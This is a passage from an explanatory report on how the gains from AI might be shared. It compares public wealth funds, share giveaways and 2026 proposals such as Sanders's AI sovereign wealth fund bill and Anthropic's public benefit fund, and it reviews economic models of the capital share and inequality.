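| Locked personal capital account with a deposit | Eased by the size of the deposit | Removed | Removed |
| Public fund that pays everyone | Eased by the size of the payment | Removed | Removed, since citizens can't sell |

Bostrom's open global investment model depends on the behavior in the first row of the table. Opening the market helps savers whom the law now keeps out, but Swedes could already buy shares freely, and most who owned none still didn't buy any after receiving $300,000. His suggestion that governments or charities buy shares for people would do more, because it doesn't rely on each person deciding to invest.

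Locking accounts causes a serious problem if AI takes jobs, because a 35-year-old who loses work can't use AI shares locked until 60 to pay the rent. Letting people withdraw in an emergency solves that problem, but then those with the least savings sell first, possibly in the middle of the boom. A public fund can avoid this choice by keeping the shares and paying out part of the return every year, though citizens then depend on politicians to continue the payments. A locked account could also pay out its dividends, but young technology companies rarely pay any, so it would have to sell a small portion of its shares each year instead.

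## Public funds and citizen accounts: past cases and the 2026 proposals

Governments have tried two ways of giving shares to people who would never buy them. Alaska and Norway kept the shares in public funds, each now worth more than $100,000 per resident. Britain, Czechoslovakia and Russia transferred shares directly to individuals, many of whom had sold or lost control of them within a few years. The 2026 proposals for AI companies copy both designs, but most involve too little money to change how people live.

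### Alaska and Norway

Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, children included, an equal yearly dividend. According to the summary of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Alaska's fund holds over $89 billion and paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025.

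Alaska's fund holds about $120,000 for each of the state's 740,000 people. The legislature may draw roughly 5% of the fund's value a year, or $6,000 per person. The dividend was only about a sixth of that, and most of the rest paid for state services. Alaska has no state income tax, so part of the money in effect spares better-off residents a tax they would pay elsewhere.

The dividend also depends on politics. It was $3,284 in 2022, when the fund was smaller than it is now. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend, and the state's supreme court later ruled that dividends must compete with other spending in the state budget. Still, equal payments have continued for more than four decades, and they matter most to the poorest families. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend hadn't reduced the share of Alaskans in work, although more of them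 worked part-time.

Norway spends its oil wealth through the state budget instead of paying dividends to citizens. Since 1996 it has put its oil revenue into a fund now worth around $2 trillion, or $360,000 for each of 5.6 million Norwegians. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, the return it expects after inflation. That is roughly $10,700 per person and covers about a quarter of the budget. Norwegians who own no shares therefore benefit through schools, hospitals and pensions, while private shareholdings in Norway remain very concentrated.

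Norway's fund invests only abroad, so it already owns part of the AI industry. If its stake in Nvidia matches the 1.5% it owns of the world's listed shares, that holding is worth about $9,600 per Norwegian. The typical member of a Vanguard workplace plan in America has about $7,200 in all the big AI companies combined. Norwegians may be better placed to gain from an AI boom than most Americans, though they depend on parliament to spend the money well.

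### Britain, Czechoslovakia and Russia

In the 1980s Margaret Thatcher's government sold state companies to the public, pricing the shares low and advertising the sales heavily. Buyers of British Telecom shares in 1984 paid a first instalment of 50p, and the price closed at 93p on the first day. The number of individual shareholders in Britain rose from about 3 million in 1979 to about 11 million in the early 1990s.

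But the proportion of British listed shares owned by individuals fell from 28% in 1981 to 20% in 1990, and is now around 11%. Most of the new shareholders held tiny amounts, often in a single company, while pension funds and insurers bought far more. Many of the new shareholders sold quickly, and at British Aerospace more than four in five of the original shareholders had gone within two years. The low sale prices also moved money from taxpayers in general to people who had the cash to apply for shares.

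From 1992, Czechoslovakia let any adult buy a booklet of 1,000 points for about a week's pay and bid the points for shares in state companies. Most adults took part, but few knew which companies to choose, so in the first round they handed about 70% of the points to investment funds. One fund promoter, Viktor Kožený, promised people ten times the price of their booklet after a year. The law gave small shareholders little protection, and insiders at some funds and companies moved the assets into their own businesses, a practice Czechs called "tunnelling".

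Russia's vouchers were even easier to lose. In late 1992 the government gave each of its 148 million citizens one voucher, which they could swap for shares or immediately sell for cash. The usual street price was $20 or less, so all the vouchers were worth about $3 billion. Many people sold theirs in a year of very high inflation, and others gave them to funds that later vanished. Managers and workers got majority stakes in most companies, and managers then bought out many of the workers. In 1995 the state passed stakes in some of its most valuable oil and metals companies to a few bankers through auctions that were rigged or barely contested.

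These were poor countries with weak courts, and an American who received free shares in a listed AI company would face much less risk of outright theft. Early selling is a more general problem, as India's share lotteries showed.

### The 2026 proposals

In 2019, before the current AI boom, researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute drafted the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever reach a level on the order of 1% of the world's output. That would be about $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any company earns today. The clause would cost a company nothing unless its profits reached that level, which made it easy to sign, but it would also have shared none of the gains from the boom so far.

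Sanders's bill, introduced on 18 June 2026, would take effect almost immediately. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a one-time 50% tax that companies would pay in their own stock. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off the AI part, so that the public got a stake only in that.

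The shares would go into a fund at the Treasury. Each year the fund would spend 5% of its average market value over time on direct payments to Americans and on things like health care, education and housing, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). A seven-member commission would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party.

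By August the bill had one sponsor and hadn't moved beyond the Senate Finance Committee. It has little chance while Republicans control Congress.

The AI companies have endorsed milder versions. The bill's summary quotes OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. It also quotes a suggestion from Anthropic for national funds that hold stakes in AI. WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Sanders to discuss a fund built from the companies' stock. The stake discussed for OpenAI has been up to 5%, a tenth of what Sanders wants.

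President Trump has also called for a national wealth fund, in a February 2025 executive order that didn't mention AI. The government has since taken stakes in steel, rare earth and chip companies. But Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order can't create one (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*).

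Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours universal capital accounts, a form of universal basic capital. In June 2026 he wrote that the main challenge in an economy transformed by AI would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits".

Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a corporate fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approved. It announced this in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), a month before it listed. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. (Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, ties the extra shares to revenue targets, but Anthropic's announcement ties them to value.) The money might go to charities or directly to "specific populations", such as workers harmed by AI.

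Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so nobody outside the company has a legal claim on the shares the fund holds. Until the fund sells or donates them, they are much like shares Anthropic has never issued, and other shareholders give nothing up. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive the money.

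The same week, Elon Musk said that every child in America would get one share of SpaceX next year, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

The only scheme already running is Trump Accounts, a federal program for children that opened in July 2026. The government deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into low-cost funds that track mostly American shares. The child generally can't withdraw the money before turning 18. Families, employers and others can together add up to $5,000 a year.

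Those extra payments could make the accounts very unequal. If shares return 7% a year, the government's $1,000 grows to about $3,400 by the time the child turns 18. A family that also adds $5,000 every year would have about $173,000, or 51 times as much. As in Oklahoma's trial, the deposit would give every child something, but families with spare money would own most of the total.

### What each proposal would pay

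One formula covers all the proposals that involve a fund:

yearly payout per person = public's stake × company value × payout rate ÷ number of people

Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion for half of the AI companies implies that they are worth $14 trillion in total. If the fund paid out 5% of its $7 trillion each year, it would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. The table applies the same 5% to the other proposals, and then divides each payout among the world's 8.2 billion people.

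| Stake | Value | Yearly payout at 5% | Per American | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill: 50% of AI companies worth $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 | $43 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 | $4.30 |
| Anthropic's fund: 5% of $2.2 trillion | $110 billion | $5.5 billion | $16 | $0.67 |
| Anthropic's fund plus earlier pledges: about 20% | $440 billion | $22 billion | $65 | $2.70 |
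| 5% of OpenAI, if it is worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $7 | $0.30 |

The 20% in the fourth row is Anthropic's own estimate, as EconoTimes reports it. It includes the founders' pledges.

A 5% stake in even one of the world's most valuable companies can't do much for 340 million people. Anthropic's $5.5 billion would come to $16 for each American, but it would pay $20,000 a year to 275,000 people, so directing the money to workers who have lost their jobs makes more sense than dividing it among everyone.

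The payout could grow if Anthropic's value rose tenfold to $22 trillion and the board added shares every time it could. If each step requires a 50% rise from the previous step, there would be five steps, and the fund would own 15% of the company and pay about $490 per American. If each step requires a rise of 50% of the original baseline, there would be 18 steps, and the fund would own 41% and pay about $1,330 per American. The short announcement fits either reading, and in both cases the board decides whether to add shares.

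Musk's gift is harder to price because it is a number of shares, not a percentage. The United States has about 73 million children. For every $100 of SpaceX's share price, the gift would give each child $100 of stock and cost $7.3 billion, which is less than 0.4% of the company's value in mid-November.

None of these sums would replace a salary. To pay every American $12,000 a year at a 5% payout, a fund would need about $82 trillion, more than the combined value of the S&P 500. For the fund in Sanders's bill to reach that size, the AI companies would have to become nearly 12 times as valuable.

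### Where the 5% comes from

Fortune (2026) describes the cheques as coming from an expected 5% dividend from the AI companies, but the big technology companies pay dividends of well under 1% of their value, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't pay any. The fund would therefore have to raise most of the $350 billion by selling shares.

If the Sanders fund sold 5% of its holdings every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years. Payments would stay level only if the companies' value grew by about 5.3% a year. Norway spends 3% of its fund each year to avoid this problem. At that rate, the Sanders fund would pay each American about $620 a year.

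The size of the stake also depends on how many new shares companies issue. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, notes that the bill would override company rules on issuing new shares. A company with a billion shares would have to issue another billion for the public to own half of it. If it issued only half a billion, the public would own a third, and the payment would fall to about $690.

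### Who would gain and lose under the Sanders bill

A $7 trillion fund is worth about $52,000 for each of 135 million households, but every shareholder would lose half the value of their AI holdings. A household therefore comes out ahead if it owns less than about $104,000 of AI shares. If AI companies make up 30% of its share portfolio, roughly as in an S&P 500 fund, the limit is a total portfolio of about $350,000.

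Most Americans are far below that. The average household in the bottom half has around $9,000 in shares and mutual funds and $11,000 in a workplace account, so it would give up about $3,000 at most. Households in the next 40% average about $121,000 and $105,000 respectively, and would give up at most $34,000. Both groups would come out ahead. The average household in the next 9% has $1.7 million outside workplace accounts and would lose about $255,000. No other arrangement in these sections would shift nearly as much ownership towards ordinary people.

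The $52,000 isn't wealth a family could sell or leave to its children, and it is worth that much only if later governments keep paying. The calculation also assumes the tax wouldn't make the companies less valuable, and critics of the bill think it would.

### A stake compared with a tax

A government that taxes profits already has something close to a non-voting stake. Suppose a company makes a $100 billion profit and pays the 21% federal corporate tax. The government gets $21 billion, the same as it would get from a 21% stake if there were no tax and the company paid out all its profits. If the public also took half of the shares, it would receive half of the remaining $79 billion, for a total of $60.5 billion. A corporate tax of 60.5% would split the profits the same way.

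A profit tax raises money when a company reports a taxable profit, which may be years after investors have bid up its shares. Anthropic can't have owed much profit tax after its large loss in the first nine months of 2026, but a 5% stake in it is worth $110 billion today. A government that takes shares now gets part of the value of the profits that investors expect. But the shares could lose value if those profits never arrive, a risk the government doesn't take by taxing profits.

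They also affect future investment differently. In principle, a one-time levy on existing companies does not discourage investment, because nobody can avoid it by investing less. But Sanders's tax also applies to each new AI company when it crosses the $200 million threshold, so founders and their backers would expect to lose half of any company that did well. The threshold also discourages growth. A start-up with $190 million in receipts might be worth $5 billion. If it sold another $11 million of AI services, its owners would have to hand over $2.5 billion. Some would stop growing, split the company or sell it abroad. A higher tax on very large profits would avoid this sudden charge.

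Equity has an advantage over a tax if companies can move, because a fund that owns shares keeps receiving its part of the profits wherever the company goes, while a tax depends on the company staying within the government's reach. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, give this as one reason to treat a public fund as a stronger claim than a tax-funded basic income.

### Who controls the capital

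Trammell and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, rank the main proposals from least to most by how much control they give citizens over the machines and companies that would produce most income. Philanthropy gives recipients no control. With a basic income, citizens can vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies. A public fund adds a shareholder's votes, although the state casts them. Universal basic capital gives the votes and dividends directly to people. The last proposal, which is deliberately extreme, also gives each citizen a switch that can turn off some of the equipment.

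The switch is meant to replace the leverage workers get from being able to strike. Workers have had political power partly because the economy stops without them, and some people fear that democracies would stop supporting citizens whose work was no longer needed. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already make large payments to retired and disabled people. But they see why someone might want a firmer guarantee than a future government's goodwill.

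They also give three reasons for the state to choose shares for people instead of paying cash and letting them decide whether to buy. The first is that people might save too little or invest badly, which the Swedish lottery results support. The second is that concentrated ownership could give a few people dangerous power, so one person's shareholding protects their neighbours too. The third is that a large fund can invest in private companies that won't deal with small savers. Singapore's state funds held shares in Anthropic long before its listing, which fits that argument.

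On paper, most of the 2026 proposals give people less control than the names suggest.

| Proposal | Who benefits | Who votes the shares | Can people sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | All Americans | A commission of seven | No |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Every citizen | Not settled | Not settled |
| Amodei's capital accounts | Everyone covered, through their own account | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |
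| Anthropic's fund | Whomever the company chooses | Nobody outside Anthropic | No |
| Musk's gift | American children | Musk controls SpaceX either way | Not settled |
| Trump Accounts | Children with an account, with $1,000 for those born 2025–2028 | Fund managers | Generally not before 18 |

A Trump Account makes a child a shareholder, but the index fund manager casts the votes. So the commission in Sanders's bill might give Americans more influence over AI companies than individual accounts would, if it acted on their behalf. Trammell and Ho make the same point about a democratically run fund that uses its votes aggressively.

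### Objections to a public stake

DeHaven's main objection is that the government can't fairly regulate an industry it half owns. It buys from AI companies, investigates them and can prosecute them, and each of those jobs gets harder if a fine would reduce the public's dividend. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that a government with so much at stake would have a strong reason to keep the companies from failing. The bill forbids using the fund's money for a bailout, but Congress could still pay for one with other money.

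Some of this conflict already exists, because the Treasury collects a fifth of corporate profits and benefits when they rise. But owning half the stock would make it much worse, and a commission that voted the shares of every rival company would also weaken competition between them. Giving up the votes would reduce both problems, but it would remove the public say over AI that Sanders presents as one of the bill's main purposes.

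Norway deals with the conflict by investing only abroad, so that its fund never owns the companies its government regulates, and by limiting the fund to a small share of any one company. Politics has still affected how the fund invests. In November 2025 parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions, partly because ministers feared that the rules would force it to sell its shares in big American technology companies over their work for Israel.

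The Sanders fund would also invest in only one industry, while Norway's fund owns shares in thousands of companies, as well as bonds and property. American technology shares fell by more than three quarters between 2000 and 2002. A similar fall would cut the yearly payment from $1,030 to under $260, though the averaging would delay the cut. Sanders's office says that companies, not the government, would bear such losses. The Treasury would be protected, but families who had come to rely on the payments would lose income.

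A good reply to this is that AI shares would insure people against losing work to AI. If the technology replaces many workers, the shares should be worth a lot just when people need the money, and if it disappoints, most people will still have their wages. The insurance is imperfect because AI could destroy jobs while fierce competition keeps developers from getting rich. A sensible compromise might be to take AI shares at first and gradually swap some of them for shares in other companies.

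DeHaven also rejects the comparison with Alaska and Norway, because those governments put money from oil they already owned or controlled into a fund, whereas Sanders would take property from investors. Sanders answers that AI companies built their models on the work of millions of people, so the public already has a claim. The bill would surely end up in court over whether a 50% tax paid in stock is a tax or a seizure that requires compensation under the Constitution.

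Another risk is that companies leave the United States. Analysts quoted by The Center Square said the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push work overseas. The bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters abroad if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. That would make the tax hard for existing companies to escape, but it would do little about founders who start new companies abroad.

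Foreign shareholders would have the strongest complaint. They own about 32% of listed American shares, so they would provide a good part of the $7 trillion and receive none of the payments. If Norway's public fund owns 1.5% of the companies, it would lose about $105 billion to the American fund, or nearly $19,000 for each Norwegian.

Defenders can reply that foreign governments can tax AI companies on their own territory or start their own funds, as Anthropic's suggestion of national funds implies. That works for Norway or Singapore, which have money to invest. It does little for Nigeria or Pakistan, which have few AI companies to tax and little cash to invest in American ones. Sharing the same payout with the whole world would give everyone $43 a year. That is trivial in a rich country but two weeks' income for somebody living on $3 a day, and American voters would have to accept $43 instead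 of $1,030.

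## What models predict if income shifts from wages to capital

Most Americans live on wages, so for now a good job matters more to them than a share portfolio. AI could change that by raising the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of companies, machines and buildings instead of to workers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel put its historical range in rich countries at 20% to 40%, though it has recently reached 44% in American business outside farming. If it rose much further, each household's income would depend far more on share ownership, which is very uneven.

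### How the capital share feeds into inequality

A simple formula gives any group's share of national income:

group's share of income = capital share × group's share of capital income + (1 − capital share) × group's share of wages

As an invented example, suppose the top tenth of people get 70% of capital income and 30% of wages. With a capital share of 0.35, their share of all income is 0.35 × 0.70 + 0.65 × 0.30, or 44%. If AI doubles the capital share to 0.70, their share becomes 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30, or 58%. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) traces this type of calculation to the economist James Meade, who used it in 1964.

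The share of national income going to everyone outside the top tenth falls from 56% to 42%. They could still end up richer, because AI may make the economy bigger. National income would have to grow by a third to keep their income the same. If it doubled, their income would rise by 50% and the top tenth's by about 160%.

If a public fund took a share of all the country's capital from existing owners, in proportion to what they have, and paid the income from it equally to everyone, the top tenth would get only a tenth of those payments.

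| Public fund owns | Top tenth's share of income, capital share 0.35 | Top tenth's share of income, capital share 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 58% |
| 5% of all capital | 43% | 56% |
| 50% of all capital | 34% | 37% |

The 5% fund barely changes the result, while the 50% fund more than cancels the effect of the higher capital share. A fund would need to own a third of all capital to hold the top tenth's share at 44%. With a capital share of 0.70, the 5% fund would pay each person 3.5% of the average income and the 50% fund would pay 35%.

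Senator Sanders's plan is closer to the middle row than the bottom one, even though it would take half of the AI companies. The fund's $7 trillion is about 6% of the $111 trillion of shares outstanding at the end of 2025, and a smaller fraction of all capital, which also includes houses and machinery. That fraction would grow if AI companies grew faster than the rest of the economy.

The formula holds each group's share of capital income fixed, which is a weakness. Moll and colleagues calculate that in 1980 the top 1% of Americans received 15.3% of capital income and 8.3% of wages. Each extra percentage point on the capital share would have raised the top 1%'s share of income by only 0.07 points. Their share actually rose from 10% to 20% by 2012, so most of the increase must have come from something the formula leaves out.

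### When automation raises the return on wealth

Moll and colleagues think automation makes ownership more concentrated. In the textbook model, by contrast, automation makes capital more profitable, so people save more. The extra capital pushes the return back down to where it started, and workers end up with all the long-run gains.

In their model, savings never fully catch up, because fortunes keep disappearing. Each year a household has a 4.5% chance of losing everything it has built up, which stands in for business failures, deaths and heirs who spend it all. The return on wealth then stays higher for good:

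return on wealth = savers' impatience + p × σ × capital share

Here p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, σ measures how strongly people resist moving their spending from one year to another, and the capital share is net of wear and tear. With p at 4.5% and σ at 2, a ten-point rise in the capital share adds 0.9 percentage points to the return. A family that keeps its fortune for decades earns that extra return every year, so the gap between the biggest fortunes and the rest widens.

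They applied an extended version of the model, with riskier investments, to the rise in the share of American income going to capital from 34.5% in 1980 to 42.8% in 2014, assuming that the automation of routine jobs caused all of it. In the long run, real wages fell by 10% for workers a quarter of the way up the wage distribution and rose by 7% near the top. Total income fell by 5% to 10% in the bottom half and rose by 55% for the top 0.1%. The model reproduced roughly 70% of the actual increase in inequality at the very top. When they removed the loss of fortunes from the model, everyone's income rose by 10% to 18%.

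The fall in wages depends on how little this kind of automation raised productivity. Under competition, any productivity gain goes either to workers or to the owners of capital:

productivity gain = (1 − capital share) × wage growth + capital share × growth in the cost of using capital

With a capital share of 0.345 and a 10% rise in the cost of capital, if productivity rises by 2.5%, as in the paper's basic example, average wages fall by about 1.5%. If AI raised productivity by 10% with the same rise in the cost of capital, wages would rise by 10%. So a rising capital share doesn't by itself make workers poorer.

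A more serious limitation for studying share ownership is that only about 7% of households in the model can invest in business capital, while the rest hold safe bonds. Moll and colleagues chose that number to match the top of the income distribution, which may be reasonable for that purpose, but more than half of American families own at least some shares. Because the model fixes the percentage of households that can invest, it can't show what would happen if many more owned business capital.

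### A simulation of AI in Britain

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, adapts this model to AI using British survey data on 28,588 workers. AI could do much of the work of about 60% of those near the top of the income distribution, compared with 15% near the bottom, the reverse of the pattern for routine automation. The high earners also owned most of the shares.

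They first assumed that AI would raise the capital share by 5.5 points between 2014 and 2048, as much as automation had over the previous 34 years. They then let companies choose how much AI to use. The table gives changes in the Gini coefficient in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Simulation | Capital share | Output | Average wage | Gini for wages | Gini for wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
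| Past automation | +5.5 points | +9.6% | +0.2% | +2.05 | +6.89 |
| AI, same rise in capital share | +5.5 points | +10.6% | +0.2% | −1.73 | +7.18 |
| AI, companies choose how much to use | +10.2 points | +20.7% | −0.5% | −3.91 | +13.67 |

In this model, AI makes wages more equal because it takes over the work of well-paid people. Wealth still becomes much more unequal, since the same people gain as shareholders. Companies adopt more AI when they can choose how much to use, because replacing a highly paid worker saves more than replacing a low-paid one.

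The result for wages depends heavily on which workers AI makes more productive. When Rockall and colleagues assumed that AI would also make many well-paid workers more productive, the fall in the wage Gini shrank to 0.22 points. The increase in the wealth Gini hardly changed, at 7.16 points.

They also simulated a 15% tax on capital, with the money paid out equally to every household. The wealth Gini fell by 3.74 points and the poorest households were better off. But average wages fell by 11.8% and output by 26.9%, which would leave the British economy about 12% smaller than it was before AI.

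That is an enormous loss from a tax that raises 5.6% of national income, and the exact figure is somewhat doubtful. Many countries already tax company profits at more than 15% without losing nearly as much. But the simulated tax is harsher than a profits tax because it falls on the whole cost of using a machine, including wear and tear. It also applies to every new machine, unlike a one-time transfer of existing shares to a public fund.

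### The inequality spiral

Trammell and Patel look further ahead, to a time when machines can do almost everything people do. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so when rich people buy more hammers, each hammer earns less and the workers who can use them earn more. Economists call labour and capital complements when adding capital without adding workers lowers the return on capital so much that capital's share of income falls. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that labour and capital have not been easy to substitute for each other, at least in the United States.

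If robots can do the work, this brake disappears, because owners can keep adding robots without running out of workers. Nearly all income eventually goes to capital. How fast one family's wealth grows relative to another's then depends on the return each earns and how much of it each saves. Suppose one family earns 10% and reinvests 80% of it, while another earns 8% and reinvests half. The first fortune grows by 8% a year and the second by 4%, so the ratio between them doubles about every 18 years. If both reinvested half, the difference in returns alone would take about 72 years to double it.

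Trammell and Patel argue that inequality would level off only if everyone had the same tax rate, saving rate and return, and no shocks to their wealth. Even then, the Gini coefficient for income might settle around 0.95. The highest recorded in any country was 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

What people own at the start matters because a home would help its owner less than shares would. Property makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to an economy of robots and data centres. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to bring in foreign equipment for underused workers to operate. Each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

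Their main remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide so that owners can't move their machines to a tax haven. They also suggest heavier taxes on large inheritances, help for small savers to pool their money, and rules that encourage companies to list publicly. They describe Bostrom's open global investment model as an extreme case of this last policy. It could narrow the gap in returns between rich and poor savers, but it would do nothing about the gap in how much they save, or about people who start with no capital.

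### Replies to Trammell and Patel

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could push capital's share of income up to 60% or 70%, but he doubts it would reach 100%. Reaching 100% requires either that people have no advantage in any task, or that building more machines stays worthwhile forever, however many already exist.

Fast progress makes that second condition harder to meet because it makes machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, each extra dollar of hardware must earn 33 cents a year. Once it earns less, people stop adding capital and the capital share settles somewhere below 100%. This is a good objection to the word "forever", but it is less reassuring about the next few decades. In the invented country above, the top tenth get 58% of income when the capital share is 70%.

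Albrecht also argues that a capital tax would hurt the workers it was meant to help. Suppose savers won't invest for less than 4% after tax. With a 20% tax on returns, companies have to pay 5% before tax, so they buy fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more the tax shrinks the stock of machines. Coordinating the tax globally doesn't solve this, because people can still avoid it by spending their money instead of investing it.

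The British simulation supports him on wages, but it also shows the poorest households gaining once they receive the payments, which his argument leaves out. His objection also weakens as wages become a smaller part of income. Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth, and by more than it would today, but they see hardly any other way to limit inequality once machines do all the work.

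In *Dos Capital*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputes several that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. He doubts that people will remain the main owners of capital, that they will be able to invest sensibly when AI systems far outthink them, and that the legal system will respect property on any scale. If AI systems could own property, for example, he would expect them to earn better returns than people and eventually own nearly everything.

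This applies to public funds as much as to private portfolios, since any share is a legal claim that a court has to enforce. But Zvi thinks that if the rules did hold, a very small tax could make everybody rich by today's standards, so he sees inequality as a problem mainly when wealth buys political power.

Trammell and Patel narrowed part of this disagreement with a clarification in January 2026. They use "full automation" to mean that production doesn't need human labour, and they accept that wages could still be very high in dollar terms. Their prediction is about who owns what fraction of the total.

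### Do wealthy people earn higher returns?

Wealth concentrates faster if the rich earn more on each dollar, and the best evidence on this comes from Norway, where tax records cover the whole population. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used 12 years of these records. People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned annual returns about 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th, or about 10 points higher after tax. Returns varied even among people who held the same kinds of assets, and some people earned higher returns year after year.

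That gap overstates the difference between a middle-class saver and a millionaire, because people near the bottom often pay interest on debts. Some of the extra return at the top probably also rewards risk, or the work that owners put into their own businesses.

Moll and colleagues cite the same study's estimate that 74% of the differences in returns came from luck, meaning risks particular to one person's investments, and the rest from lasting differences between people. In their model, luck is enough to produce great fortunes because a few investors happen to do well for many years in a row. Trammell and Patel's argument relies more on the lasting differences, since those are what compound from one generation to the next.

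Piketty found that America's largest university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones from 1980 to 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. A large public fund could earn higher returns for the same reasons and pass them on to people with no savings. After 30 years, $1,000 invested at 7% would be worth about $3,300 more than at 5%.

### Paying people income or giving them capital

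A government can spread capital income by taxing it to pay everyone a universal basic income, or by giving everyone a stake in capital, called universal basic capital. If the tax rate equals the share of capital given out, the two policies split income the same way, just as a profits tax and a non-voting public stake do.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model an economy made up of physical capital (including chips and robots), human thinking and AI software. In their model, wages keep a stable share of national income as long as some essential tasks still need people. Once AI can do every task, physical capital's share rises towards 100%.

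A capital tax and universal basic capital both reduce income inequality in either case. A capital tax leaves ownership as concentrated as before, so owners still have reason to hide their wealth, move it abroad or lobby for lower payments. Universal basic capital changes who owns the capital, and its payments grow with the capital stock without any new law. Payments funded by a capital tax will fall behind unless they are tied to capital income.

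But Growiec and colleagues say the stakes must not be transferable, because otherwise people would sell them and ownership would become concentrated again. This worry is realistic, since more than half of the winners in India's share lotteries sold their shares within six months.

Their most surprising prediction is that the income going to AI software will shrink in the long run, even if it soars at first, because software is easy to copy while chips and robots are scarce. If they are right, a fund that holds only the shares of AI developers could own the wrong part of the industry, and revenue from a tax on the use of AI models would shrink too. Sanders's bill also covers data centres and robotics, but Anthropic's fund holds only Anthropic shares.

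Their framework includes no simulation and leaves out how people would change their saving in response to each policy. Those changes in saving produced the huge losses in the British simulation, so the framework's ranking of policies is a guide to direction but can't show which policy would leave people best off.

### Wages, competition and the first transfer

All of these economists' models predict that if capital's share of income rises and ownership of capital stays the same, income from wealth becomes a bigger source of inequality. Their predictions about wages differ, mostly because they make different assumptions about how completely machines can replace people and how much more the economy produces as a result.

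Competition among companies matters too, because capital income includes profits from charging more than cost. Moll and colleagues show that higher prices increase top inequality just as automation does. Before tax, their formula is:

capital share with profits = (markup − 1 + capital's share of costs) ÷ markup

If capital accounts for 35% of costs and companies throughout the economy set prices 20% above cost (a markup of 1.2), the capital share would rise from 35% to 46%. The top tenth in the invented country would then get 48% of income instead of 44%, even if machines replaced no workers. Strong competition between AI developers would prevent some of this increase.

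At full automation, however, capital accounts for all costs, so the formula gives a capital share of 100% whatever the markup. Competition can still make products cheaper and move income from software companies to chip makers, but it can't move any back to wages. Ownership of capital therefore matters most in this case.

The size of the first transfer and the rate at which the public spent its returns would then have lasting effects. Suppose capital earns 10% a year and private owners spend 4% of their wealth each year and reinvest the rest of their returns. A public fund that starts with half of all capital keeps its half only if it pays out no more than 4% of its value a year. If it pays out 5%, its share falls to about 43% after 30 years. If it pays out everything it earns, its share falls to 15%, and a fund that started with 5% of all capital and did the same would end up with less than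 1%.
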